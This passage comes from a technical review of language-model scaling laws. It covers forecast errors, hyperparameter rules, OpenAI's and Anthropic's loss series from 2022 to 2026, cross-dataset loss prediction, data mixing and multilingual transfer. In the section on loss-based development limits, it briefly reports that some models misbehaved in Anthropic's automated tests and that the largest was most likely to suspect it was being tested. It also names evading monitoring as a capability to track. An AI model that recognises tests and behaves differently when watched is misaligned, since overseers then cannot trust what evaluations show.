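Zhao and Ren point out that the effect of an error in the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the extrapolation factor. With E fixed, an error of 0.01 in the exponent changes the reducible loss by 2.3% after a tenfold extrapolation and by about 9% after a 10,000-fold one. But the reducible loss is several times smaller at the longer range, so the error in nats barely grows. A wrong E and a change in the curve's shape are larger risks over long extrapolations. Zhao and Ren recommend testing for both by holding back some of the small runs and looking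 for a trend in the errors.

Standard confidence intervals give little warning of these problems because they are calculated as if the formula were correct and the errors followed a bell curve. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi simulated training results resembling those of the Pythia models and found that these intervals were too narrow for compute beyond the fitted range.

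### Forecasts that missed

Most published misses come from papers that propose a new formula and use an older one as the baseline. *Skaling* reports that in the test on StepFun's highest-compute runs, the additive formula did worst near the most efficient ratio of tokens to parameters, where its average error was 3.47%. The coupled formula's average error was below 0.9% in every range of ratios.

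*Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) reports that its baseline, a Hoffmann-type formula, overestimated the loss of the largest models tested, which had about 1.07 billion parameters. The researchers had trained a neural network to correct the baseline's errors, but at this scale its corrections could push the forecasts even higher.

Forecasts can also be poor when they are based on models that are too small. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and used it to predict the losses of models with 60 to 600 million, some of which were trained for 64 passes over their data. The typical error was 0.079 in the logarithm of the loss, or about 8%, compared with 0.048 for the runs in the fit. The paper describes this as clean transfer across scales, but at a loss of 3 nats, an 8% error is 0.24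 nats, which is more than the reduction in loss that either formula in the table above predicts from a tenfold increase in compute.

### Settings have to scale too

A forecast assumes that the lab trains its large model as well as its small ones. OpenAI couldn't tune GPT-4 extensively at full size and gives this as the main reason for developing training methods that behave predictably across scales. The learning rate matters especially, because the best value usually falls as models and training runs grow. Meta used peak learning rates of 0.0002 to 0.0004 in its small Llama 3 runs but 0.00008 for its flagship model.

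Several labs use power laws for these settings as well. DeepSeek's fits had the best learning rate falling as C^(−0.125) and the best batch size growing as C^0.327. For Delphi, Marin multiplied the learning rate by

(2.5 billion / D)^0.3

which reduces it to about a fifth for a run of 600 billion tokens. Dial gives a newer rule for the 535-billion-parameter model, in which doubling either the number of tokens or the width of the network lowers the learning rate by 21%, if the batch size stays the same.

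These rules are extrapolations too. If one of them fails, the large model's loss will be above the forecast even if the law for well-tuned models is right. Poor tuning of the small runs can have the same effect, because it tends to steepen the fitted curve.

Small runs can reveal other faults before they become expensive. Huxiu reports that Marin's four trial models had abnormally sized gradients, so the team added a penalty on the network's raw output scores to keep the large run from diverging.

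### Which forecasts reach the public

Published forecasts are probably more accurate than forecasts in general. Labs have little reason to publicize a miss, and if the loss drifts above the forecast early in a run, a lab may stop the run and fix the problem, leaving no final result to compare with the forecast. A lab can also measure loss on many kinds of text and publish only the one where the forecast was most accurate. OpenAI did disclose that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems in a coding benchmark, although results on the other groups were roughly as expected.

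Preregistration deals with much of this, because the forecast stays on record even if it turns out to be wrong. That makes Marin's forecasts better evidence than OpenAI's, even though OpenAI extrapolated much further for GPT-4. But Marin's forecasts come from one team, and the most accurate of them covers a 300-fold increase in compute. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 scaling papers and found no consensus on how far beyond its fitted range a law stays accurate. Only 13 of the papers involved training any model with more than 2 billion parameters.

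## The measured loss of frontier models, 2022 to 2026

The leading closed labs almost never disclose the loss of their largest models. But in November and December 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic released series of loss figures going back to 2022 and 2023, so outsiders can now follow the loss of frontier models over several years.

### OpenAI's series

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. He argues that AI developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of text, so the predictor's loss is what he most wants to track.

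OpenAI kept a set of code from its own codebase out of training and measured every model on it. According to Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, OpenAI already relied on such private data for GPT-4.5. By contrast, public test questions or close variants of them often appear in the huge web collections used to train models.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives several of the later values:

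| OpenAI model | Loss on OpenAI's code |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 |
| o1 | 0.904 |
| o3 | 0.902 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 |

If the losses are in nats per token, perplexity fell from about 2.5 for GPT-4 to 2.1 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, probably because they share a base model, in which case the series contains fewer pretraining runs than model names.

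Most of the improvement came at the start and end of this period. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

### How sharp the break in 2026 is

Two days after OpenAI's post, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to loss against release date, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster.

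The ratio of seven is imprecise. The fit estimates a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break from only 13 OpenAI models. A Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend. The earlier slope averages a drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with almost no net change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Without GPT-3.5, that slope would be close to zero and the ratio much larger.

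One possible explanation is that OpenAI fell behind on pretraining and then caught up. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems, applied its accumulated research and used computing power that it had been unable to exploit before. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming together. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is certain, but considers it the default and criticizes METR for omitting it.

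A change of tokenizer may have hidden some earlier progress. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 entries, and GPT-4o used one of about 200,000. thezvi reports a concern that the published losses don't correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the test code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 per token. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be an improvement of about 6%, rather than the 1% in the table. The trend before 2026 would look less flat, and the break less sharp. The tokenizer can't explain the fall during 2026 unless OpenAI changed it again.

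Measured improvements in loss may also depend on the choice of test text. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that newer models do better on OpenAI's code because developers now put more emphasis on code in training. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov's study of 19 open-weight reasoning models, offers some evidence against this. Ivanov measured the base models' losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all newer than the models' training data, and found that the three sets of losses correlated strongly. But correlated losses can still fall at different speeds, as Magic's did on code, research papers and maths problems. Also, none of the models Ivanov tested came from OpenAI.

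thezvi also notes that OpenAI acknowledges its test set is small. That matters less for the trend than for the individual values, because every model predicted the same text and an unusually easy or hard sample would shift all of them in the same direction.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own series. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it as a response in kind to Pachocki. Jared Kaplan was the first author of OpenAI's 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. These are the values that 凤凰网 lists, with the date of Fable 5.2 corrected to November:

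| Anthropic model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Early 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
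| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves are comparable, because each lab measured loss on its own code and in its own units. Anthropic's numbers are about a third of OpenAI's, but that doesn't show that its models predict code better. The difference in units alone could account for a gap of this size. At four bytes per token, for instance, a loss of 0.9 nats per token is 0.32 bits per byte.

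Even the shapes of the loss curves need some care to compare. A company with very repetitive code has a lower irreducible loss on that code than a company with varied code has on its own, so the same model improvement would produce a different percentage fall in each company's loss. A shared public test set would remove this problem, but developers would have to keep it out of their training data.

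Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but METR finds the change less clear than at OpenAI, according to Techkoll. METR suggests this is partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

In the published values, the acceleration depends heavily on unreleased models. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year (7%) from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.022 a year (9%) from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. From Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model, it fell by 0.043 a year. METR's fit for OpenAI used only released models, and by that standard Anthropic's curve has no obvious break in 2026.

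Release dates also distort the timing. Anthropic had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.238 in August, three months before it released Fable 5.2 with almost the same loss. Delays of a few months hardly affect a trend over four years, but they can considerably change a slope estimated from nine months.

### Loss against time and loss against compute

The OpenAI and Anthropic charts plot loss against date, and neither gives the compute used to train each model. They can't confirm or refute an exponent, because a small increase in compute with a high exponent can produce the same fall in loss as a large increase with a low one.

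The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 on OpenAI's code illustrates the problem. Effective compute here means the compute that the older model's training recipe would have needed to reach the new loss, so it includes the benefit of better methods and data. The answer depends on the assumed law:

| Assumed law | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Exponent 0.05, no constant | 37 times |
| Exponent 0.03, no constant | about 400 times |
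| Exponent 0.154, irreducible loss 0.5 | 19 times |
| Exponent 0.154, irreducible loss 0.6 | 73 times |
| Exponent 0.154, irreducible loss 0.7 | about 3,400 times |

The first exponent is the apparent exponent from OpenAI's 2020 study of web text, and the second is close to what Magic measured on its private code. The other rows use the exponent implied by Hoffmann's fit. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the irreducible loss on its code, though the unreleased model shows that this loss is no higher than 0.732.

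These figures are also relevant to gw's explanation of the break. At an exponent of 0.05, METR's slope after February 2026 would require effective compute to grow about 40-fold a year, compared with about 1.6-fold a year before the break. But a 37-fold increase over the three years and eight months between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra is only 2.7-fold a year. A lab that added little effective compute for most of that time and then caught up could produce both slopes without any change in the scaling law. A catch-up is therefore plausible, but these figures don't rule out a real acceleration in research.

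Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with training operations on the horizontal axis. That would help a lot, but it wouldn't show the exponent directly, because OpenAI changed its recipe from one model to the next. Suppose the true exponent is 0.05 and the 37-fold gain came from 10 times as much compute and a recipe 3.7 times as efficient. A line through the two models would then have an apparent exponent of 0.08. To separate the effect of compute from that of the recipe, OpenAI would also have to publish the losses of smaller models trained with each recipe, like those it used for the GPT-4 forecast.

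Better recipes seem to explain much of the progress at Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and another author of the 2020 study, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, and many used much less. That limit is less than three times the compute of Meta's flagship Llama 3 model from 2024. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms and thinks a model's loss is now a much better guide to its ability than its total training compute. He adds that compute remains essential because Anthropic needs a lot of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

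### Whether pretraining had stopped paying off

In 2024 and 2025, many commentators concluded that pretraining had run its course. Lee (2024) gave one of the main reasons in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*: for about a year, the leading labs had released surprisingly strong smaller models, but no bigger ones that were dramatically better than the previous best.

OpenAI's released models made almost no lasting progress in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and the loss of Anthropic's three Sonnet models stayed at 0.279 for eight months. thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

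A flat loss over time is poor evidence that the scaling law has failed. The law predicts a lower loss only if effective compute rises, and a lab that releases smaller models may be using its gains to make them cheaper. A chart of loss against release date doesn't show the progress made when a small model matches an older, larger one.

GPT-4.5 is the best test in the series because OpenAI made it larger. Its loss was 0.876, compared with 0.904 for GPT-4o. That corresponds to 1.9 times the effective compute at an exponent of 0.05, or 2.9 times at 0.03. If OpenAI used much more than that, the result was disappointing, but the chart doesn't show the compute. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, GPT-4.5 scored 137 and GPT-4o scored 127, so lower loss did come with higher capability. But o1 scored 142.5 with the same loss as GPT-4o,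 and o3 scored 149 with almost the same loss. Both had extensive reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

Labs therefore had a good reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, whether or not pretraining still worked. The fall in loss to 0.761 and then 0.732 has since shown that pretraining could still lower it, which rules out the stronger claim that loss had reached a floor near 0.9. Raschka reads OpenAI's data as confirmation that pretraining never plateaued, but the record before 2026 does not support so strong a conclusion, because OpenAI's released models showed little reduction in loss for almost three years.

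The recent fall in loss hasn't produced a matching jump in benchmark results. According to Techkoll, neither the Epoch index nor METR's capability index shows a break in early 2026. In an informal research note on 5 December, METR researchers offered a hypothesis to explain this. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas these benchmarks let the model write many tokens of reasoning before it answers. Models may differ in how well they use those extra tokens, and OpenAI's earlier models may have improved mainly at using them.

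### Loss as a limit on development

Pachocki published the series partly to support a proposal to slow AI development when necessary. Labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan agrees that labs should coordinate and calls loss an excellent research tool, but he raises three objections to using it as a limit. First, loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Second, developers could raise the measured loss at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training. Third, a limit could push labs towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be less safe. His evidence is preliminary.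 In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, the larger ones misbehaved less, but the largest was the most likely to suspect that it was being tested. He would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and the speed-up of AI research by AI. Ivanov's study roughly measures the effect behind the first objection. Among open-weight models with equal base-model loss, scores on the Epoch index still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the pace of the best open-weight models. If the same held for closed labs, a limit on loss could at most halve the rate of progress.

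## Loss on text unlike the training data

OpenAI's and Anthropic's charts each show the loss on one private collection of code. Such a chart is informative about other text only if losses on different kinds of text fall together. Kaplan and colleagues tested whether they do in 2020 by training models only on WebText2 and measuring each model's loss on WebText2, English Wikipedia, Common Crawl (a large archive of web pages) and two collections of books.

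The loss on each of the other collections also followed a power law in model size, with nearly the same exponent. It was slightly higher than the loss on WebText2, and the gap grew very slowly as the models got larger. The loss on the other collections depended only on the WebText2 loss, so a large model partway through training did about as well on them as a smaller, fully trained model with the same WebText2 loss. Depth made no difference among models with about 1.5 billion parameters, except that a 12-layer model overfitted one of the book collections.

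If loss on other text is higher than loss on the training distribution by a constant amount, the two can't fall with exactly the same exponent. Adding 0.3 nats to the 2020 parameter law lowers its apparent exponent between a million and a billion parameters from 0.076 to 0.069, which is close enough to fit the description "nearly the same". The test collections were largely ordinary prose, like much of the training text, so the result is weak evidence about code or mathematics.

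### Predicting one loss from another

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, compared much more varied text. They trained 88 models on each of six datasets, using 2 × 10^17 to 4.8 × 10^19 operations per model. The datasets were general web pages (FineWeb), educational web pages (FineWeb-Edu), mathematical and scientific text (ProofPile 2), code (StarCoder) and two mixtures (SlimPajama and SmolLM Corpus). They then paired models that had the same size and number of training tokens but different training data, and fitted

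L_target = K × (L_source − E_source)^κ + E_target

L_source is the loss of a model trained and tested on one dataset, and L_target is the loss of the paired model trained and tested on another. The two E values are the irreducible losses of the datasets, and K and κ are fitted constants. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call this a shifted power law because it relates the reducible losses, L − E. If the reducible loss on the source data falls as C^(−a), the reducible loss on the target data falls as C^(−κa), so κ is the ratio of the target exponent to the source exponent.

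Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 nats on FineWeb-Edu, where the estimated irreducible loss is 1.97. Its reducible loss is 1.03. For code, K is 0.63, κ is 1.10 and E is 0.85, so a model of the same size trained on the same number of code tokens should have a loss of

0.63 × 1.03^1.10 + 0.85 = 1.50

The table applies the published fits to all five target datasets, and also shows what happens when the FineWeb-Edu loss falls to 2.5:

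| Target dataset | K | κ | E_target | Loss when FineWeb-Edu is 3.0 | Loss when FineWeb-Edu is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 1.01 | 1.00 | 2.17 | 3.21 | 2.71 |
| SlimPajama | 1.05 | 0.97 | 1.97 | 3.05 | 2.54 |
| SmolLM Corpus | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.53 | 2.63 | 2.09 |
| ProofPile 2 | 0.60 | 1.07 | 1.32 | 1.94 | 1.62 |
| StarCoder | 0.63 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 1.50 | 1.16 |

Across all pairs of datasets, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13, so the exponents differed by little more than a tenth. The curves also extrapolated well to models with 3.3 billion parameters, trained with 20 times the compute used for the largest model in the fits.

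These relationships can save a lab many training runs. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained only eight models on a new dataset and translated an existing scaling law from another dataset. The translated law explained about 99% of the variation in loss among all 88 models trained on the new dataset. A law fitted to the eight models alone explained between 45% and 97.5%, depending on the dataset. The method requires knowing the irreducible loss, which is hard to estimate accurately, and the researchers suspect that errors in these estimates cause most of the method's failures.

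### Testing a model on a different kind of text

In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, both losses came from the same model. The shifted power law also works for this case once E_target is replaced with the lowest loss on the target text that unlimited training on the source text could reach. A constant gap is then the special case in which K and κ are both 1.

Most pairs of datasets gave nearly straight lines. The clearest exceptions came from models trained on text with little or no code and tested on code. As their loss on web pages fell, each further reduction brought a smaller reduction in their loss on code. The curves also levelled off well above the loss that training on code can reach. Gadre and colleagues likewise found that their forecasts of loss on code were often poor for models trained on C4.

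On some multiple-choice tests, by contrast, loss falls faster than it does on FineWeb-Edu. Brandfonbrener and colleagues measured the loss on the text of the correct answers. For the science questions of ARC-Easy, the fitted κ was only 0.36. When the loss on FineWeb-Edu falls from 3.0 to 2.5 nats, the fitted loss on the ARC-Easy answers falls about twice as much, from 4.80 to 3.79. For HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, κ was 1.08, and the same drop on FineWeb-Edu lowers the fitted loss by about 0.5 nats.

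Results for individual tests are noisier than for large text collections. The researchers' best method for predicting the losses of their 3.3-billion-parameter models was off by 1.2% on HellaSwag but by 10.2% on ARC-Easy.

### Which training choices move the line

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested which training choices change the relationship between losses. Using more than 6,000 checkpoints, they changed one choice at a time and measured the area between the old and new curves over a range of 2 bits per byte. Dividing that area by the width of the range gives the average distance between the curves, which was about 0.11 bits per byte for new training data and 0.01 or less for changes to the tokenizer, architecture, model size, context length or optimizer settings.

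One of their comparisons shows the size of the effect in nats. It uses models with about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens of training. Llama is a transformer, while Mamba has no attention and instead carries information forward in a compact state that it updates at every token:

| Model | Training text | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.89 |
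| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 4.02 |
| Llama | The Pile | 3.32 | 2.75 |
| Mamba | The Pile | 3.32 | 2.75 |

Switching the architecture changes the loss on the Pile by at most 0.13 nats. Switching the training text changes it by more than 1.1.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that two models with the same training data and the same training loss have similar losses on other text, however they reached that training loss. This extends the 2020 result on depth and training stage to much larger differences in design. Architecture can still affect how much compute a model needs to reach a given training loss.

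The one exception was a group of publicly released models that deviated noticeably from the curves, possibly because they use the same parameters for the embedding table and the output layer. The team's own models were small, with at most 420 million parameters, but the public models it added had up to 20 billion.

### Gaps between subjects and varieties of English

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, measured whether scale closes the gaps between groups of test text. They trained 85 models on each of three datasets, for 255 in total, with compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 operations. Two of the datasets, DCLM and Nemotron-CC, come mainly from the web, and Nemotron-CC adds synthetic rewrites. The third, CommonPile, contains only public-domain and openly licensed text. The researchers took the best model at each budget and fitted

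L_group / L_baseline = γ × C^Δ

γ sets the initial gap, and Δ is the baseline's exponent minus the group's. If the group starts with the higher loss, a negative Δ means that the gap is closing.

The gaps in loss between academic subjects mostly closed as compute increased. Held and colleagues compared the loss on humanities questions with the loss on science and mathematics questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For models trained on CommonPile, the gap shrank from 29% at 10^18 operations to less than 5% at 10^20. It shrank from 21% to 4% with Nemotron-CC, but only from 21% to 12% with DCLM.

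The effect of more compute varied across varieties of English. The test text was the written part of the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words from each country. With each tenfold increase in compute, the gap with American English narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points for Canada and hardly changed for Singapore. It widened by 0.3 to 0.8 points for Nigeria and 0.5 to 0.9 for Sri Lanka.

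Part of this widening may come from expressing the gap as a percentage. Suppose the loss on American English falls from 1.10 to 0.85 bits per byte as compute grows a hundredfold, and the loss on another variety is always 0.06 higher. The percentage gap then grows from 5.5% to 7.1%, or 0.8 points per tenfold increase in compute, which is about as fast as for Nigeria and Sri Lanka. The formula has no term for irreducible loss, so it can't distinguish slower improvement from a higher irreducible loss.

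The amount of training text in each variety probably also matters, as it does for different languages. Across ten national collections, the gap closed faster, or widened more slowly, in countries with more English speakers online, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84. The initial gaps were not clearly related to the number of speakers, so the percentage effect alone is unlikely to explain this pattern.

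Held and colleagues also varied model size and training length separately. Increasing model size changed the gaps between varieties in much the same way as increasing compute did, but training for longer barely changed them. However, they tested longer training on a model with only 40 million parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

### Compressibility and quality

A model's total loss on a text, in bits, is the length to which an ideal compressor could shrink the text using the model's predictions. A text with a low irreducible loss is therefore highly compressible. Brandfonbrener and colleagues estimated irreducible losses ranging from 0.85 nats per token for code to 2.17 for general web pages. They used the same tokenizer throughout, and it may cut code into shorter pieces than prose, which could explain some of the range.

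The exponents varied much less. The coefficients for the six datasets imply that reducible loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent between 0.21 and 0.23. In these experiments, then, the compressibility of the text had a large effect on the irreducible loss but little effect on how quickly reducible loss fell with compute.

The effect of data quality is harder to isolate. The estimated irreducible loss is 0.20 nats lower for FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of FineWeb, than for FineWeb itself, and the exponent is the same. But each model was tested on the kind of text it was trained on, so the filtered text may simply be easier to predict. A fair comparison would test all the models on the same text.

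Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared models trained on different datasets using the same tests, and the ranking of the datasets depended on the test. Their Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a loss of 2.24 nats on the MMLU answers, while one trained on C4, a less selective web collection, had a loss of 5.33. On HellaSwag, the C4 model did slightly better, with a loss of 2.95 against 3.02. Filtering for educational pages made the training data much better for predicting answers to academic questions, but not for predicting everyday scenes.

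### Laws for mixtures of training data

Developers usually combine web pages, code, books and other sources, and the proportions affect the loss on each kind of text. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, found that this effect is predictable. For a fixed model size and amount of training, they wrote the loss on one kind of text as a constant plus an exponential function of the proportions:

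L = c + k × exp(t₁h₁ + t₂h₂ + …)

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the shares of the sources. A source with a lower t reduces the loss more when its share increases.

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, brought model size and data into the same formula:

L = E + 1/(C₁h₁^γ₁ + C₂h₂^γ₂ + …) + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term is the part of the loss that depends on the training mixture. The formula was fitted to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on different mixtures of seven sources, and then used to predict the losses of models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The average error was 1.39%, with errors ranging from 0.31% on C4 to 4.45% on Wikipedia.

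This additive formula is another version of parallel improvement. Two mixtures keep the same difference in loss at every scale, so the best mixture for a small model is also best for a large one. Shukor and colleagues also tried a joint formula, in which A and B depend on the mixture and the best mixture can change with scale. It halved the error on Wikipedia to 2.09% but doubled the error on GitHub code, and the average error fell only to 1.30%. Also letting the exponents depend on the mixture reduced the average error to 1.21%. Like the comparison of six datasets, this suggests that training data has little effect on the exponents.

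Other researchers doubt that the best mixture stays the same as models grow. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) argues that earlier mixture laws extrapolate poorly to large models and proposes one in which model size and mixture interact. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests that such an interaction arises because different kinds of text require shared basic skills but also specialized ones, which compete for a model's limited capacity. In four experimental settings, the mixtures this theory predicted gave lower perplexity than those from either Ye and colleagues' or Shukor and colleagues' formula.

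A suitable formula can still produce a poor mixture if its coefficients are wrong. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that existing mixing methods often set their coefficients inaccurately, and attributes the methods' inconsistent results to this. Shukor and colleagues also assume an unlimited supply of text from every source. A small, high-quality source would run out in a long training run, and repeating it would change the best mixture.

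### Pretraining as extra fine-tuning data

Developers can also train a model on general text and then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller dataset of the kind they care about. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much data the first stage saves. They trained some models only on Python code and others on ordinary text followed by Python. The effective data transferred, D_T, is the amount of additional Python that a model trained only on Python would have needed to match a pretrained model of the same size. When Python was scarce, they found

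D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

where D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters, and N leaves out embeddings.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives about 140 million characters, or 470 times the fine-tuning data. The researchers estimated about 1,000 times from the loss curves for this case, so the formula can be off by a factor of two. With ten times as much Python, the multiplier falls to about 70. Making the model ten times as large increases the benefit roughly as much as using a hundred times as much fine-tuning data.

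With a fixed amount of Python, the loss of models trained only on Python stopped falling once they reached a certain size. The loss of pretrained models kept falling as they grew, though more slowly than it would have with plenty of Python. When half the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, the exponent for model size stayed at 0.38 but the constant was 11 times as large.

The pretraining text contained some Python, which could have inflated these results. Hernandez and colleagues estimated that hidden Python would have to make up about 0.3% of the text to explain their larger models' performance before fine-tuning. They then added that much Python to the text. If hidden Python were the whole explanation, the effective data should have doubled, but it rose 4.5-fold. They concluded that most of the benefit came from the ordinary text.

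With more than 100 million characters of Python, small models of about a million parameters did better when trained only on Python than when pretrained and then fine-tuned on it, and much longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification and note that better training settings might prevent it.

Later work has applied the idea to other tasks. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use effective data transferred to choose the proportions of different fine-tuning datasets. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) prefers a formula for the loss itself:

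L = (G + A × p^(−α)) × f^(−β) + E

where p is the number of pretraining tokens plus one and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. G limits how much pretraining can help. Setting this loss equal to the loss without pretraining (p = 1) gives the multiplier:

[(G + A) / (G + A × p^(−α))]^(1/β)

The fine-tuning data f cancels out, so under this formula pretraining multiplies small and large datasets by the same factor. In Hernandez and colleagues' experiments, however, the factor fell steeply as the dataset grew. If the coefficients are positive, the factor also can't be less than 1, so the formula can't account for the small models that pretraining made worse.

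## Scaling in many languages at once

Text in one human language can replace some of the text a model needs in another, just as ordinary text can replace some Python code. A model that has learned Spanish needs less Portuguese text, because the two languages share vocabulary, grammar and subject matter. Researchers call this transfer. But the languages also compete for the same parameters. Interference is the extra loss on one language that comes from also training the model on others. The growth of interference as developers add languages is called the curse of multilinguality.

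A scaling formula can represent the balance of the two effects through p, a language's share of the training data. It can also replace N with an effective number of parameters, the size of a single-language model that would reach the same loss.

### Translation models

*Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) fitted a law to models that translate between two languages. These models have an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Enlarging one has a different effect from enlarging the other, so each has its own exponent:

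L = E + β × N_e^(−a) × N_d^(−b)

If both parts grow in proportion, this becomes an ordinary power law in N plus a constant.

In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023) extended the law to models that learn two translation tasks at once, such as English to German and English to Chinese. They trained more than 200 models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, excluding embeddings, and varied the share of training examples from each task. Every task had at least 600 million sentences, so model size was the main limit on the loss.

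Changing a task's share p changed the multiplier β but left the exponent and the irreducible loss the same, within the uncertainty of the fits. Doubling the model therefore removes the same fraction of the reducible loss whatever the mixture. The effective number of parameters for a task follows from its multiplier:

N_eff = (β_1/β_p)^(1/α) × N

where β_1 is the multiplier for a model trained on that task alone. The fraction N_eff/N doesn't depend on N. For translation out of English, it was roughly equal to p, but small shares did better than that. German with 5% of the examples had the use of more than 15% of the parameters. For translation into English, the corresponding figure was more than 30%.

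German gained no more from being paired with French than with Chinese. But all these languages had plenty of text, so the experiments left out the languages with the most to gain from transfer.

### When added languages help

Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, trained over 10,000 small language models, with up to 45 million parameters, to measure how adding text from other languages affects loss in 252 languages. Each model had a target language with between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of text. They added 10 million to 1 billion tokens to this text from ten other languages, either the most or the least similar available. They then worked out how much target-language text would have given the same loss without the additions.

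For target languages with only 1 million tokens, adding 100 million tokens from similar languages helped the largest models as much as increasing the target text by 33%. Adding dissimilar languages helped as much as a 22% increase. Adding a billion tokens instead of 100 million brought no further benefit. Similarity in syntax explained 24% of the variation in these results, and including geography and shared vocabulary raised that to only 26%.

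For target languages with 1 billion tokens of text, adding 1 billion tokens from other languages was as harmful as removing 63% of the target text, or 88% in the smallest models. Larger models gained more from added languages and lost less, which suggests that the harm comes from limited capacity. The harm may therefore be much smaller in models with billions of parameters.

### Language families

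He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, grouped 23 languages into five families and trained more than 100 models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They multiplied Hoffmann's formula by a power of the family's share:

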